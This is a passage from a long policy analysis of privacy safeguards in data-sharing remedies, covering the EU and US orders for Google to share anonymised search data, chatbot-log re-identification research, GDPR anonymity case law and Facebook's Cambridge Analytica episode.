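The smaller ε is, the less an observer can learn about whether somebody is in the data. Suppose a company publishes the number of people who searched for a certain clinic, and each person can add at most one to the count. With ε set at 0.1, one person's presence changes the probability of any published result by about 10 per cent at most, and the noise typically shifts the count by about 10. That barely affects a count of 10,000 but makes a count of 3 useless. Low Entropy warns that repeated releases weaken the protection. If the company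 releases a fresh count every day and the same person's searches keep entering it, thirty releases at 0.1 can add up to an ε of 3, which allows that person's presence to change the probability of a set of results twentyfold. This is a practical problem for a rival search engine, which wants a continuous supply of data.

### Chatbot conversations

A company sharing search data can greatly reduce the risk of identifying people by deleting account numbers and separating each person's queries. Chatbot conversations are harder to break up because their messages build on each other. A user explains a situation, answers follow-up questions, and perhaps pastes in a contract or a doctor's letter. Deleting the user's name leaves details such as their job, an illness or a family quarrel, which may still identify them. Splitting the conversation into separate sentences would hide more, but a competitor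 would learn little about how the exchange went.

The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a company-funded think tank, surveyed 3,045 people in six EU countries in May 2026. CIPL's *A Single Standard for Anonymisation* (2026) reports that 59 per cent often use search engines for sensitive or intimate topics, and that 37 per cent use chatbots for them. Only 12 per cent said they turned mainly to chatbots for quick answers, so people seem to take intimate matters to chatbots more readily than everyday questions, though the survey asked about the two differently. Half thought it likely that somebody could trace anonymised search data back to them.

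The economist Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), used automated classifiers on about 1.1 million conversations and put only 1.9 per cent of messages under relationships and personal reflection. But ChatGPT users sent 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, so that share is about 340 million a week. Sorting by topic also misses much of what identifies people, since a request to polish a CV counts as writing help. In November 2025, the Washington Post found more than 550 email addresses and 76 phone numbers in 47,000 conversations that users had made public through shared links. People probably choose less private conversations to share, although some may not have understood that strangers could find the links.

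Language models have made free text much easier to match with outside data. The Netflix attack needed structured records of films, ratings and dates. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Simon Lermen and colleagues tested models on ordinary posts, in one case linking pseudonymous accounts on the technology forum Hacker News to LinkedIn profiles. Across their tests, the models found up to 68 per cent of the correct matches when nine in ten of the matches they proposed were right. The best older method found almost none. Many of the accounts belonged to people who had once linked their profiles publicly, which let the researchers check the answers, but such people may be easier to identify than most.

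In 2026, the computer scientist Tianshi Li studied text closer to chatbot logs. The AI company Anthropic had removed identifying details from interviews its chatbot conducted with scientists and published them. Using widely available AI models with web search, Li linked six of 24 interviews to particular scientific works, which in some cases identified the interviewee. The sample is small, and scientists leave an unusually detailed public record.

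In November 2025, an American magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. The New York Times and other publishers, which are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, wanted to see how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles. OpenAI had proposed to search the conversations itself and hand over only the relevant ones, arguing that more than 99.99 per cent had nothing to do with the case. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. The judges thought that removing identifiers, limiting the sample and restricting access through a protective order gave users enough protection.

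The order is a weak precedent for competition remedies. Its recipients are a few lawyers and experts, who receive one batch of records for one purpose and answer to a judge if they misuse it. A competitor would receive a steady supply of records and have commercial reasons to study them closely.

### When the law counts a person as identifiable

The GDPR covers personal data, meaning data about an identified or identifiable person, but not anonymous data. What a rival may do with records it receives therefore depends largely on this definition. The Court of Justice refined it in September 2025, in a dispute between two EU bodies. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), which deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank. It replaced the commenters' names with codes and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte.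 The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, found that the SRB should have told the commenters about Deloitte.

The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) holds that a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who expresses it. It also holds that coded data are not automatically personal data for everyone, because a recipient without the key may be unable to tell whose they are. However, the duty to inform people depends on what the organisation collecting the data knows at the time, so the Single Resolution Board could not avoid that duty by arguing that Deloitte, which received the coded data, did not know whose they were. The ruling concerned the data protection law for EU institutions, which defines personal data in the same way as the GDPR.

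Data can be anonymous even if identifying somebody is possible. The CJEU held that a method of identification does not count if the risk is in reality insignificant, because the law forbids the method or because it would take disproportionate time, cost and labour. But if the recipient might pass the data to a third party with reasonable means of identifying people, the data are personal for that transfer and for what the third party does with them. Google's data could therefore be anonymous when held by a search engine that receives them, but become personal if it shares them with a partner that has such means. The point about opinions matters for chatbots because users express many opinions in their conversations.

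In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, applied the ruling in draft guidance. Its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) propose three criteria. No Record Isolation means that the data contain no unique combination of attributes belonging to one person. No Linkage means that nobody can match the data with other information about the same person. No Inference means that nobody can use the data to work out something specific and meaningful about an individual. To test this, the EDPB suggests comparing what one can infer with and without the person's record, much as differential privacy does. Data that meet all three criteria are safely anonymous. Otherwise, as with almost any detailed search log, further analysis is needed of who could obtain the data and what those people could realistically do.

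The draft lists rogue employees, journalists, criminals and foreign intelligence agencies among those who may try to identify people, and warns against assuming that nobody would want to. It describes most known techniques as able to run on ordinary computers and predicts that AI agents will make them cheaper. A dataset is anonymous only if the risk of identification is insignificant for every person in it. The Court has not put a number on "insignificant", and even a one-in-a-million risk per person would expose about 100 people in a dataset of 100 million searchers.

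Contracts are likely to cause the most trouble for access remedies, because regulators use them to control what rivals do with shared data. The Wolters Kluwer post argues for judging the risk by the whole arrangement, including access controls, audits and contractual bans on identifying people. The EDPB's draft gives contracts less weight. It does not treat a contractual ban as a prohibition by law, and it allows contracts only as a complement to technical measures, because the parties may revise or ignore them. CIPL takes a similar view. The stricter position is safer for a file that anybody could copy. But it may undervalue arrangements where rivals can use the data only on a system that logs every query, because the contract then backs up a technical barrier.

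The authorities also have to decide whose identity the DMA protects. According to the Wolters Kluwer post, it protects only the person who searches, so someone else's name could stay in a query. The DMA's preamble does refer to the personal data "of end users", but Article 6(11) covers any query data that are personal, and a search for a neighbour's name and illness reveals something about the neighbour. The EDPB may still change its draft, which is open for public comment until 30 October 2026, according to the Berliner Datenschutzbeauftragte (2026), the Berlin authority that took a leading part in writing it.

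## Orders that make Google share search data

The European Commission's decision of 16 July 2026 in case DMA.100209 specifies, field by field, how Google must prepare its search records for competitors. It requires both changes to the data and contracts that bind the recipients. Google argues that the contracts cannot make up for shortcomings in the data changes, and it has taken the dispute to court.

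### The dataset that one company licensed

Google began offering European search data on 6 March 2024, the day before the DMA required it to. PPC Land, a trade publication that has reviewed most of the Commission's published reasoning, describes a quarterly file of about 30 billion rows. Each row gave a query, a country, a device type and a search result, with the number of times people had seen and clicked that result and its average position on the page.

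To protect searchers, Google included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same text in the previous 13 months. It gave a result's figures by country and device type only if at least five signed-in users had seen the result in that country and on that type of device during the quarter. Otherwise, it merged the device types, and then the countries, until the group was large enough.

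The first threshold, which limited the data to queries typed by at least 30 people, is good privacy practice because a query that many people have typed reveals little about any of them. But between 80 and 90 per cent of distinct queries over 13 months are each typed by only one user, so the threshold removed almost all distinct queries. In more than two years, only one company took a licence, and it bought only a small sample of the data.

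The data's age and price also contributed to the poor take-up. The data were on average four and a half months old on arrival, and a full quarterly file cost between €1.6 million and €9.9 million, depending on the buyer's revenue. Ted, a privacy specialist who blogs under that name, writes in *How and why Google will share anonymized search data with their competitors* that the anonymisation was the biggest single problem. He suspects that Google chose a method that suited its commercial interest. The Commission hired him in October 2025 to help design a replacement.

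### The ordered method

Each day, Google must put the previous day's searches through five steps.

1. Google deletes whatever identifies a searcher or links one person's searches, including account names, IP addresses, device identifiers and the time of day. The date stays. Google also removes the web addresses behind advertisements and delivers the records in random order.
2. Google checks every query against an allow list of terms. Software first picks out full names, street addresses, phone numbers, bank account numbers and the like, and then treats each remaining word as a term of its own. A term joins the list if more than 50 signed-in users included it in their searches over 13 months, and it stays there for five years. If a single term in a query is missing from the list, Google drops the record.
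3. Google drops any query longer than 95 per cent of the distinct queries in the same language. In English the limit falls somewhere between 50 and 75 characters.
4. Google replaces the searcher's location with a statistical region, usually of 150,000 to 800,000 people, and describes the device only as a desktop, phone or tablet. At least 1,000 signed-in users must have searched that day from the same region, on the same type of device and in the same language. If they did not, Google gives only the country, and if the group is still too small, it deletes the record.
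5. Google links up to three successive queries by the same person, but only if the person clicked a suggestion such as "Did you mean" or typed a new query that contained the previous one.

The first step does the most for privacy. It separates each person's searches, which AOL's log kept together, before Google's competitors receive them. The second and third steps remove secrets, such as passwords and parcel-tracking numbers, and long passages that people accidentally pasted into the search box. The fifth step relinks some of a person's searches, because a search engine learns a good deal from seeing how people rephrase a failed search. It links a query to a longer one that contains it, which reveals almost nothing extra.

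The fourth step is a form of k-anonymity with *k* set at 1,000. The April draft had set it at 50, and Wolters Kluwer calls the new figure much closer to what specialists consider robust. The European Commission says 95 per cent of users will be in groups of at least 29,000, while Ted gives a figure of 25,000. However, the guarantee covers only region, device and language, not the words of the query. An observer needs about 10 more bits of information to single out somebody in a group of 1,000, and about 15 in a group of 29,000, and the query may supply them, depending on what the person typed.

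The order changes most of the other terms too.

| | Google's offer | The Commission's order |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct queries removed by the main threshold | 90 to 100 per cent | 10 to 20 per cent |
| Form of the data | Quarterly totals for each result | A separate record for each search, delivered daily |
| Age on arrival | 4.5 months on average | At least seven days |
| Finest location | Country | Statistical region |
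| Behaviour recorded | Clicks | Clicks, scrolling, and time spent in broad bands |
| Longest access | Three years | Five years |
| Price | €1.50 to €9 per thousand queries | The added cost of sharing plus a capped return |

MediaLaws' *Search data privacy and the limits of heuristics* criticized the Commission's April draft for relying on rules of thumb when formal models could offer mathematical guarantees. Ted accepts that the method, unlike differential privacy, gives no guarantee against every possible attacker, but says that such a guarantee would leave too little useful data. He is probably right about the trade-off, because the noise that differential privacy adds distorts small counts. Without the guarantee, nobody can calculate the remaining risk, so researchers have to measure it by attacking the data.

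### One rare query under both rules

The search "best climbing gym Vienna 2026", an example from Wolters Kluwer, shows how the two approaches differ. Suppose four people typed it in the past 13 months.

Google's rule excludes it, since four is fewer than 30. A rival never learns that anybody asked, or which page they found useful.

Under the Commission's method, Google splits the query into "best", "climbing", "gym", "Vienna" and "2026". More than 50 people will certainly have used each of those words, and at 29 characters the query is short enough. If one of the four searched on a phone in Vienna, on a day when at least 1,000 signed-in people there made English searches on phones, Google must release the record. The rival receives the query, date, region, device type and language, as well as the results in the order the searcher saw them, which ones the person opened, and roughly how long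 they stayed. It does not learn who the person was or what else they looked up.

In May 2026 Google proposed a compromise in which a language model would replace each rare query with the closest one in meaning that 30 people had typed. The gym query might become "climbing gym Vienna". The Commission replied that small changes to a query can misrepresent what the user wanted. In its example, "bus from dundrum to red cow" became "dundrum to red cow", which no longer mentions the bus but still scored 0.97 for similarity. The Commission calculated that fewer than 10 per cent of distinct queries would have kept their original wording over 13 months.

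Rare queries made of common words can also be sensitive. The privacy researcher Lukasz Olejnik pointed out that "John Smith cancer diagnosis" would pass the April draft even if only one person had ever typed it, because "John Smith", "cancer" and "diagnosis" are each common. The final order keeps that part of the method. The Commission answers that a name in a query usually belongs to somebody other than the searcher, and that the DMA requires Google to hide only the searcher's identity.

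That answer covers most searches for names but not all, since people also look themselves up. The threshold protects a person with a rare name whom few people search for, because Google drops the query. People with common names such as John Smith also get some protection, because so many others share the name. A doctor, teacher or local politician with an unusual name has less protection, since more than 50 people may well look them up within 13 months. If such a person searches for their own name and an illness, the record will reach competitors, and a colleague who sees it could make a good guess at who typed it.

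Olejnik also described an attack in which someone searches for a target's name from 50 signed-in accounts, which would put the name on the allow list for years. To benefit, the attacker would also need to gain access to a recipient's copy of the data. Google must filter fraudulent traffic from the dataset, but it is uncertain whether its filters would detect 50 accounts used slowly.

### What recipients must promise

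The Commission's experts drew up a test for how much risk the altered data may still carry. The risk is too high if an attacker could do any of the following:

- choose a particular person and, with significant probability, find some of their searches with high certainty;
- choose a record at random and, with significant probability, identify its author with high certainty;
- identify large numbers of people with high certainty by fairly simple methods.

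A dataset still passes this test if a few of its billions of records are identifiable. The Commission calls the remaining risk residual and relies on contracts and audits to make it insignificant. As European Law Blog explains, the Commission cites *EDPS v SRB* and judges whether people are identifiable to the search engines that receive the data. Google's lawyers contend that the data must be anonymous before they leave Google, so recipients' promises cannot count.

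Only search engines may apply, but the Commission counts AI chatbots that search the web as search engines. An applicant needs at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU and either two years of service there or more than €50 million of investment. Google may refuse companies under EU sanctions and companies controlled by a state that poses a serious cyber-security or data-protection risk. Wolters Kluwer objects that governments, which have access to intelligence, normally make such judgments and that a private competitor is badly placed to do so. Google can also ask the Commission to exclude an applicant on grounds of public security.

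A recipient must keep the data in a separate computing environment, where nobody can search them together with other records or copy them out. It must not try to identify searchers or work out which records came from the same person. It must log all access, pass nothing to third parties, and delete the data after 13 months.

The recipient may use the data only to improve its search engine, for example its spelling suggestions, ranking or choice of pages to index. A chatbot company may use the data to improve the component that finds web pages, but not to train its general-purpose language model. If it trains a smaller model on the data, such as one that ranks results, it must check before release that the model does not reproduce records in a way that could expose searchers. Without that check, the model could still reproduce someone's search after the company had deleted the original record.

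An independent auditor must confirm that the safeguards exist before Google delivers any data. Another audit follows within six months and then one every year, and the Commission can order extra ones. The April draft would have allowed 15 months before the first follow-up audit. Google criticized this and asked for six, which led to stricter rules without reducing what rivals receive.

Google's best argument is that recipients could match the shared data with their own logs. Many people use more than one search engine, and each recipient already knows its own users by account or IP address. If someone types the same unusual question into Google and a rival on the same day, an employee who could see both logs could connect the two records. The ban on combining datasets prohibits this, and the separate environment makes it difficult, but an employee could still remember an odd query and look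 it up in the other system. Ted replies that a company caught cheating would lose valuable data and whatever it had spent on using them. That would deter a company but might not deter a curious employee, for whom access logs and the risk of dismissal matter more.

The Commission also had to prevent Google from removing more data than privacy requires. Wolters Kluwer observes that cost-based pricing makes licence fees trivial for Google, giving it an incentive to delay or degrade the data. Google chooses the software that detects personal data, and a detector that flags too much would delete useful queries. The Commission therefore requires Google to use publicly available detectors, justify its settings, and tell recipients every quarter what share of queries each detector removed.

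### The two-hour attack

On 27 April 2026, eleven days after the Commission published its draft, Google told Politico that its security team had linked individual queries to named users in less than two hours. Some of the queries revealed sensitive details, such as a pregnancy.

The Commission accepted that the exercise was useful for exploring worst cases but disputed what it showed. Google had taken at least two months to test one week of Irish searches, using 10 to 15 engineers, outside experts and substantial computing power. Its team faced none of the access controls, logging or monitoring that a recipient must have, and it had selected extreme examples. In the Commission's view, Google had not shown that an attacker could find a chosen person, identify random records with much success, or identify people in large numbers. Ted adds that Google had largely not checked whether its identifications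 were correct.

The stronger objections are that hand-picked examples cannot show how common a problem is and that an unverified match may be wrong. The missing safeguards matter less than the Commission suggests, because a thief who stole the file from a recipient would not face them either. Google's exercise is therefore a reasonable simulation of a leak. The size of Google's team also offers little reassurance if, as the EDPB expects, AI agents make such work cheaper.

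Google also counted queries that contained both a name and an exact address, and found about 2,400 in one week of searches across the European Economic Area. At that rate, a recipient storing 13 months of data would hold roughly 135,000. The Commission calls such queries exceedingly rare. Google did not apply the 50-user threshold when counting, and the threshold would remove most private home addresses, since few are searched for by that many people. Some of the addresses may also have been doctors' surgeries or offices.

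The Commission's two outside experts mainly tested whether an attacker could reassemble one person's searches from unlinked queries. In the first experiment, a language model grouped queries that might come from the same user, concentrating on sensitive topics. The experts then examined by hand the five most sensitive of 30,000 possible groups. Many groupings were wrong, and none of the correct ones directly identified anybody. But five is a small sample. Even if an attacker could identify the searcher in 40 per cent of such groups, all five attempts would fail about 8 per cent of the time.

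In the second experiment, the experts measured how often an attacker could correctly link queries of differing similarity. In a set of 1,000 queries, the success rate was as low as 10 per cent for queries on a similar topic and close to guessing for unrelated queries. The result for unrelated queries is the more reassuring one, because unrelated clues identified the woman in AOL's log.

Google found a mistake in the experts' report, which gave a 20 per cent success rate for linking very similar queries in a set of 5,000. The correct figure was about 50 per cent, and the 20 per cent was for a set of 50,000. The Commission called this a clerical error with no effect on its findings. That is fair for unrelated queries, but the corrected figure shows that an attacker could often link near-identical searches in the smaller sets. This hardly matters for searches about a climbing gym, but someone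 who rewords a medical question several times may add a detail each time, and linking the searches could reveal those details together. Google also objected that the experts had studied mostly English queries from a single day, whereas a recipient will hold more than a year of searches in many languages.

Both sides complained about access. The Commission's experts asked for data on 11 February but could not use it properly until 8 April, after trouble with Google's cloud system. Google said that the system was never meant for privacy tests and that its own outside experts had no difficulty with it. Ted acknowledges that the Commission tightened the order where Google's tests showed too much risk, by removing advertisers' links, enlarging the regions and raising the minimum group size. Although Google ran the tests in its own interest, they made searchers safer.

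Google's conduct in the public consultation hurt its credibility. It contacted more than 60 academics, think tanks, trade associations and others, and sent at least 15 of them a leaflet stating that the data would be released "in the wild". At least 30 of those it contacted responded to the consultation or approached the Commission, and at least 18 respondents had a recent financial or professional tie to Google. When the Commission asked, Google confirmed that it had paid several respondents for taking part. The Commission says it judged every submission on its merits. That was right, since payment does not make a technical argument wrong, but the number of critics is poor evidence of how widely independent experts shared Google's concern. The Commission also paid Ted, as he discloses. He wrote his blog post without payment, but the Commission checked it for accuracy and confidential material.

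In June, Google proposed 60 days to develop the anonymisation further with a panel of privacy advisers, followed by 30 days of independent testing. The Commission refused because the DMA gives it six months to finish such proceedings. Google had had more than two years to offer something better, but first suggested an alternative in March 2026. Still, the refusal left outsiders little opportunity to attack the final version, because the Commission sent Google its revised measures on 8 June and adopted the decision on 16 July. The Commission will review the measures every two years, and it can reopen the case earlier if independent tests reveal a material change in the facts.

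### Google's court action and the deadlines

Google sued the Commission in the General Court on 29 September 2026. In a statement quoted in *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data* (Schwartz, 2026), it said the order would force it to "share people's private search history without sufficient anonymization". The complaint about anonymisation is arguable, but "search history" is misleading because recipients can see at most three linked queries. Google also told the Commission that rivals could copy the output of its algorithms and that the measures would expropriate its intellectual property.

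An action before the General Court does not suspend a Commission decision, so Google also asked for interim measures. A spokesperson quoted in CNA's *Google asks EU court to suspend order* said the order "risks serious harm to the privacy of European users". To obtain interim measures, an applicant must show that its case is arguable on first view and that waiting for judgment would cause serious and irreparable harm. The judge then weighs the competing interests. The EU courts normally require the harm to fall on the applicant itself and consider harm to others only in the final weighing. Google will therefore probably need to show that it would suffer such harm itself, perhaps through a lasting loss of its users' trust.

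Irreparable harm is also harder to prove here than it would have been for AOL, whose file anyone could copy. If a court annuls the order, it can have a handful of audited companies delete the data they hold. But it cannot make people anonymous again once they have been identified, which is Google's strongest reason for requesting a suspension before the first delivery. On 2 November 2026, Macfarlanes described both the action and the request for interim relief but reported no ruling on either.

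In the meantime, the Commission's timetable applies. By the end of August, Google had to send the Commission its application form for review and publish a web page on search engines' rights and how to apply. Model licences, test samples and cost estimates were due by September. The finished dataset was due in November, along with technical details on the delay before delivery and on the personal-data detectors. It is unclear whether Google met the November deadline. Its price offer is due by January 2027. Recipients must also pass their first audit before they get any data, so competitors are unlikely to receive real searches before early 2027.

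### The American order

A monopolization case in the United States led to a similar duty. Judge Amit Mehta found in August 2024 that Google had unlawfully maintained its search monopoly, largely through contracts that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers. On 2 September 2025 he refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser but ordered the company to share some of its data.

The order applies to part of Google's search index and what it calls user-side data. The definition, quoted in slides from the Knight Georgetown Institute (2026), covers data that a search engine obtains automatically from its interaction with the user's device, including data from rare and local queries. The main source is Glue, an internal Google log of searches and how people responded to the results. Judge Mehta left out data about advertisements, whereas the Commission requires Google to share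 each advertisement's position and how users behaved around it, but not the advertiser's identity.

To receive the data as a "qualified competitor", a company must meet data-security standards, accept regular security and privacy audits, show that it plans to invest and compete in search, and pose no risk to national security. The government plaintiffs decide who qualifies, with advice from a technical committee of outside experts. Under the EU order, oddly, Google examines its own competitors' links to foreign states. The committee also helps decide which privacy safeguards Google must apply before it releases user data. Google may charge only the marginal cost, which European search companies cited when arguing against Google's prices.

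Judge Mehta thus postponed the question that took up most of the Commission's and Google's effort. His order has no equivalent of the 50-user or 1,000-user thresholds. A committee can adjust the safeguards as attacks improve, without the formal proceedings that a change to the EU order would need. But neither Google nor its critics can test a method that does not yet exist. And if the committee sets the protection too low, American users have no general federal privacy law like the GDPR to rely on.

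Google filed its notice of appeal on 16 January 2026. It argued, as it later did in Europe, that sharing search data would endanger users' privacy, and asked for a pause in the data-sharing duties. The Justice Department and a group of states filed their own appeal in February. Google's appeal was still pending in September, when it brought its case against the Commission.

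## Facebook's open data interface, Cambridge Analytica and the closing that followed

The Google orders are too recent to show whether recipients will misuse what they get. People who warn against opening a platform's data usually cite Facebook, which let outside developers read its users' information for years, and tens of millions of profiles reached the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Facebook had opened this access to grow, without an order from any competition authority, and when it later closed the access, it shut out rivals as well as abusers.

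### How an app could read a friend's profile

Facebook opened its platform to outside developers in 2007 and launched the Graph API in April 2010. The API let apps request data from the "graph", the network of people and their connections. Users installing an app saw a screen listing the data it wanted. If they agreed, the app could collect their information and their friends'.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019) lists about thirty kinds of information that apps could read about friends, including birthdays, photos, work history and relationships. Facebook shared all of this by default, without asking the friends, except their religious and political views and the sex they were interested in. Friends could turn the sharing off, but only on a settings page for apps, which people who used no apps had little reason to visit.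 Choosing to show a post only to "Friends" did not keep it from the apps those friends used.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces both consumer protection and competition law, had called these settings deceptive in 2011. The resulting order, which became final in August 2012, barred Facebook from misleading people about their privacy controls. According to the government's complaint, Facebook added a warning to its privacy page around that time, removed it about four months after the order took effect, and kept sharing friends' data.

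### The quiz app

Cambridge Analytica was part of the British SCL group and wanted to sell voter profiling to American campaigns. Researchers at the University of Cambridge had found that the public pages people "like" on Facebook could be used to predict their personality. The FTC's *In the Matter of Cambridge Analytica, LLC* (2019) describes how the company obtained such data.

1. In early 2014, SCL approached Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge psychology lecturer who already had a Facebook app. That April, Facebook announced that new apps could no longer read friends' data, but it gave existing apps another year. Kogan's old app was therefore more valuable than any new one.
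2. Kogan set up a company, which agreed in June to collect profiles in 11 states, score people's personalities and match them to voter records. He turned his research app into a personality quiz, "thisisyourdigitallife".
3. Over the summer, the survey firm Qualtrics recruited Americans to take the quiz for a few dollars each. When half of them refused to give the app access to their Facebook data, it began promising not to download their names or anything else identifiable. It did collect their Facebook user IDs, which lead straight to their profiles.
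4. Between 250,000 and 270,000 people took part. Through them, the app collected the names, birth dates, locations and page likes of 50 to 65 million friends.
5. Kogan used the participants' answers and likes to train an algorithm, then applied it to the friends, who had answered nothing. By May 2015 he had also given SCL the data underlying the scores.

Each participant exposed the data of roughly 200 friends. SCL and Cambridge Analytica paid a little over $500,000 for the whole project, or about a cent per profile. Facebook estimated in 2018 that the app might have reached the data of up to 87 million people. The effect on voters is much less certain. The UK Information Commissioner reported in 2020 that Cambridge Analytica had relied mostly on widely available methods and that some of its staff doubted the accuracy of those methods.

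Newspapers reported the project in December 2015, and Facebook demanded that everyone involved delete the data. Kogan and SCL certified that they had deleted it, but the FTC alleged in 2019 that others still held the data or models built on it. Cambridge Analytica, by then bankrupt, never answered the charges, and the commissioners ruled against it unanimously, as Byte Back's *FTC Issues Opinion and Order Against Cambridge Analytica for Deceiving Facebook Users* (2019) reports.

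### What developers had to offer

Facebook did not give all developers the same access. The evidence comes largely from a lawsuit against Facebook by Six4Three. Its app, Pikinis, searched the photos of users' friends for pictures of people in swimwear, and stopped working when Facebook closed the old interface. A Californian court had sealed the internal Facebook emails in the case. In November 2018 a House of Commons committee made Six4Three's founder hand them over while he was visiting London, and it published a selection in December. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, objected that the emails were only part of the discussions.

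The DCMS Committee's *Disinformation and ‘fake news’*, that inquiry's final report, quotes Zuckerberg proposing in October 2012 to charge developers about ten cents per user a year for reading data, which they could pay by buying advertisements. A month later he wrote that helping outside apps "may be good for the world but it's not good for us" unless their users also shared content back to Facebook. In September 2013 an employee drafted a message telling apps to spend $250,000 a year on mobile advertising or lose access to data. The Washington Post's *Facebook allegedly offered advertisers special access to users’ data and activities* (2018) reports that Facebook denied giving large advertisers preferential access. The government's complaint alleges only that Facebook considered the $250,000 requirement, but it also alleges that a developer's financial value influenced how strictly Facebook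 punished violations.

Competitors fared worse. On 24 January 2013, Twitter launched Vine, an app for six-second videos whose users could look for their Facebook friends on the service. The same day, a Facebook executive proposed cutting off Vine's access to friends' data, and Zuckerberg replied, "Yup, go for it." The quoted exchange includes a reference to a prepared press response but none to privacy. Twitter kept Vine going for more than three years, so the committee's claim that such cut-offs "inevitably" destroyed the businesses concerned is too strong in this case.

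Facebook also had general rules against competitors. A group of states that sued Facebook alleged that it forbade connected apps to link to rival social platforms, according to *Deputy Assistant Attorney General Michael Kades Antitrust Division Delivers Remarks*. In 2013, Facebook announced that it would block apps that replicated its core functions, according to the case summary by NAAG, the association of American state attorneys general. It dropped that rule in December 2018, as the committee was about to publish the emails.

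### Closing the interface

Facebook had good privacy reasons to restrict access. By August 2013 it had decided to stop apps reading friends' data, explaining in an internal document that users should not be able to "act as a proxy" for friends who had shown no interest in an app. An audit the following month found one app making more than 450 million requests for data, about 33 times its monthly users. Even so, Facebook let existing apps keep reading friends' data until 30 April 2015. More than two dozen favoured developers kept their access after that without users knowing, some until June 2018.

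The second closing came in April 2018, after the scandal, when Facebook restricted the data apps could get about events, groups and pages and required its approval for much of the remaining access. Small developers had to rebuild their products or give up. Researchers lost tools for studying public pages, including Netvizz, which the media scholar Bernhard Rieder had run for about a decade. Facebook offered academics a dataset protected by differential privacy instead, but it arrived more than a year late, and in 2021 the company admitted that the dataset left out about half of its American users.

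Facebook also used privacy to justify shutting out people who did not rely on its API. In August 2021 it disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who studied political advertising with a browser extension that recorded the advertisements volunteers saw. Facebook cited its obligations under an FTC order, but Samuel Levine, then acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, wrote to Zuckerberg that the order did not prevent exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

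The order Facebook cited was its July 2019 settlement with the FTC. Facebook paid $5 billion, the largest penalty in the agency's history and about 9 per cent of its 2018 revenue, without admitting the allegations. It had to assess the privacy risks of new products and cut off developers who would not certify that they followed its rules or could not justify their need for data. Zuckerberg had to certify compliance every quarter.

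Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement. Chopra (2019), one of the two, blamed the incentives of behavioural advertising, which the order left in place. The privacy group EPIC's *Facebook's 2011 FTC Consent Order* likewise argues that the FTC required no meaningful change to the business. Joe Simons, the FTC's chairman, replied that the agency might have got less by going to court, according to the Daily Herald. His point about the agency's weak legal powers is fair. But the settlement also affected competition, because Facebook now risked heavy penalties for giving developers too much data but none under the order for giving them too little.

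### The closing in court

In December 2020, 17 months after the settlement, the FTC sued Facebook for monopolization. The agency challenged Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp and its refusal to give rivals access. Most American states brought a parallel case.

Judge James Boasberg dismissed the FTC's complaint in June 2021 because the agency had not plausibly shown that Facebook had market power, but he let it try again. He also ruled that Facebook's conduct over interoperability could not support a monopolization claim, for two reasons described in A&O Shearman's *Dual Facebook Enforcement Actions Dismissed In District Of Columbia*. First, a general policy of withholding API access from competitors was within Facebook's right to choose its business partners. Second, cutting off a rival that already had access, as with Vine, might have been unlawful under *Aspen Skiing* (1985),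 where the Supreme Court held a monopolist liable for ending a profitable arrangement with a competitor, but those episodes were over by 2013. The FTC was seeking an injunction, which in a case of this kind reaches "only conduct that currently violates the law or imminently will", according to a later ruling quoted in Skadden's *FTC Loses Retroactive Merger Challenge* (2025).

The revised case went ahead in 2022 without the interoperability claims. The states lost their appeal to the D.C. Circuit in *State of New York v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2023). The judges reasoned that the states' theory would mean that "a dominant firm must lend its facilities to its potential competitors" (quoted in Paul, Weiss, 2023).

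ITIF, a technology policy think tank, had defended the same result in its *Amicus Brief in the Matter of State of New York v. Facebook* (2022), arguing that Facebook had no reason to help rivals copy its main functions, least of all for free. Kades, then a senior antitrust official at the Justice Department, criticised the lower court for reading the Supreme Court's decisions too broadly. ITIF is right that a duty to share could discourage companies from opening platforms at all. But Facebook had already opened its platform and attracted developers, who could hardly have known that they might lose access if they succeeded.

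On 18 November 2025, after a six-week trial over the acquisitions, Boasberg ruled for Meta, as Facebook's parent company is now called. He found that the FTC had not proved that Meta holds a monopoly today, whatever its position a decade earlier, because it now competes with TikTok and YouTube, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses Meta Victory in FTC Case*. The FTC appealed in January 2026. Neither judgment settles whether privacy justified closing the interface, since Facebook won without having to show that it did. In the EU, *Android Auto* would now require a dominant platform in Facebook's position to give a security or technical reason for refusing Vine access.

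An American court did examine a platform's privacy reasons in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*. The start-up hiQ scraped public LinkedIn profiles, copying them with automated software, and told employers which of their staff might be about to leave. LinkedIn ordered hiQ to stop in 2017. LinkedIn pointed out that more than 50 million members had chosen not to announce changes to their profiles, presumably in part to avoid alerting their bosses. In 2019 and again in 2022, the Ninth Circuit nevertheless upheld a temporary order protecting hiQ's access. It saw little evidence that people expect privacy for profiles they have made public, and noted that LinkedIn's own product for recruiters alerted them when members changed their profiles.

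The judges were therefore willing to compare LinkedIn's warning with its own conduct, but they mainly had to decide whether scraping public pages probably broke an anti-hacking law. hiQ's federal antitrust claims had already failed in the lower court. In late 2022 the trial judge found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban on scraping, so its early victory created no lasting right of access.

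### Whether openness caused the leak

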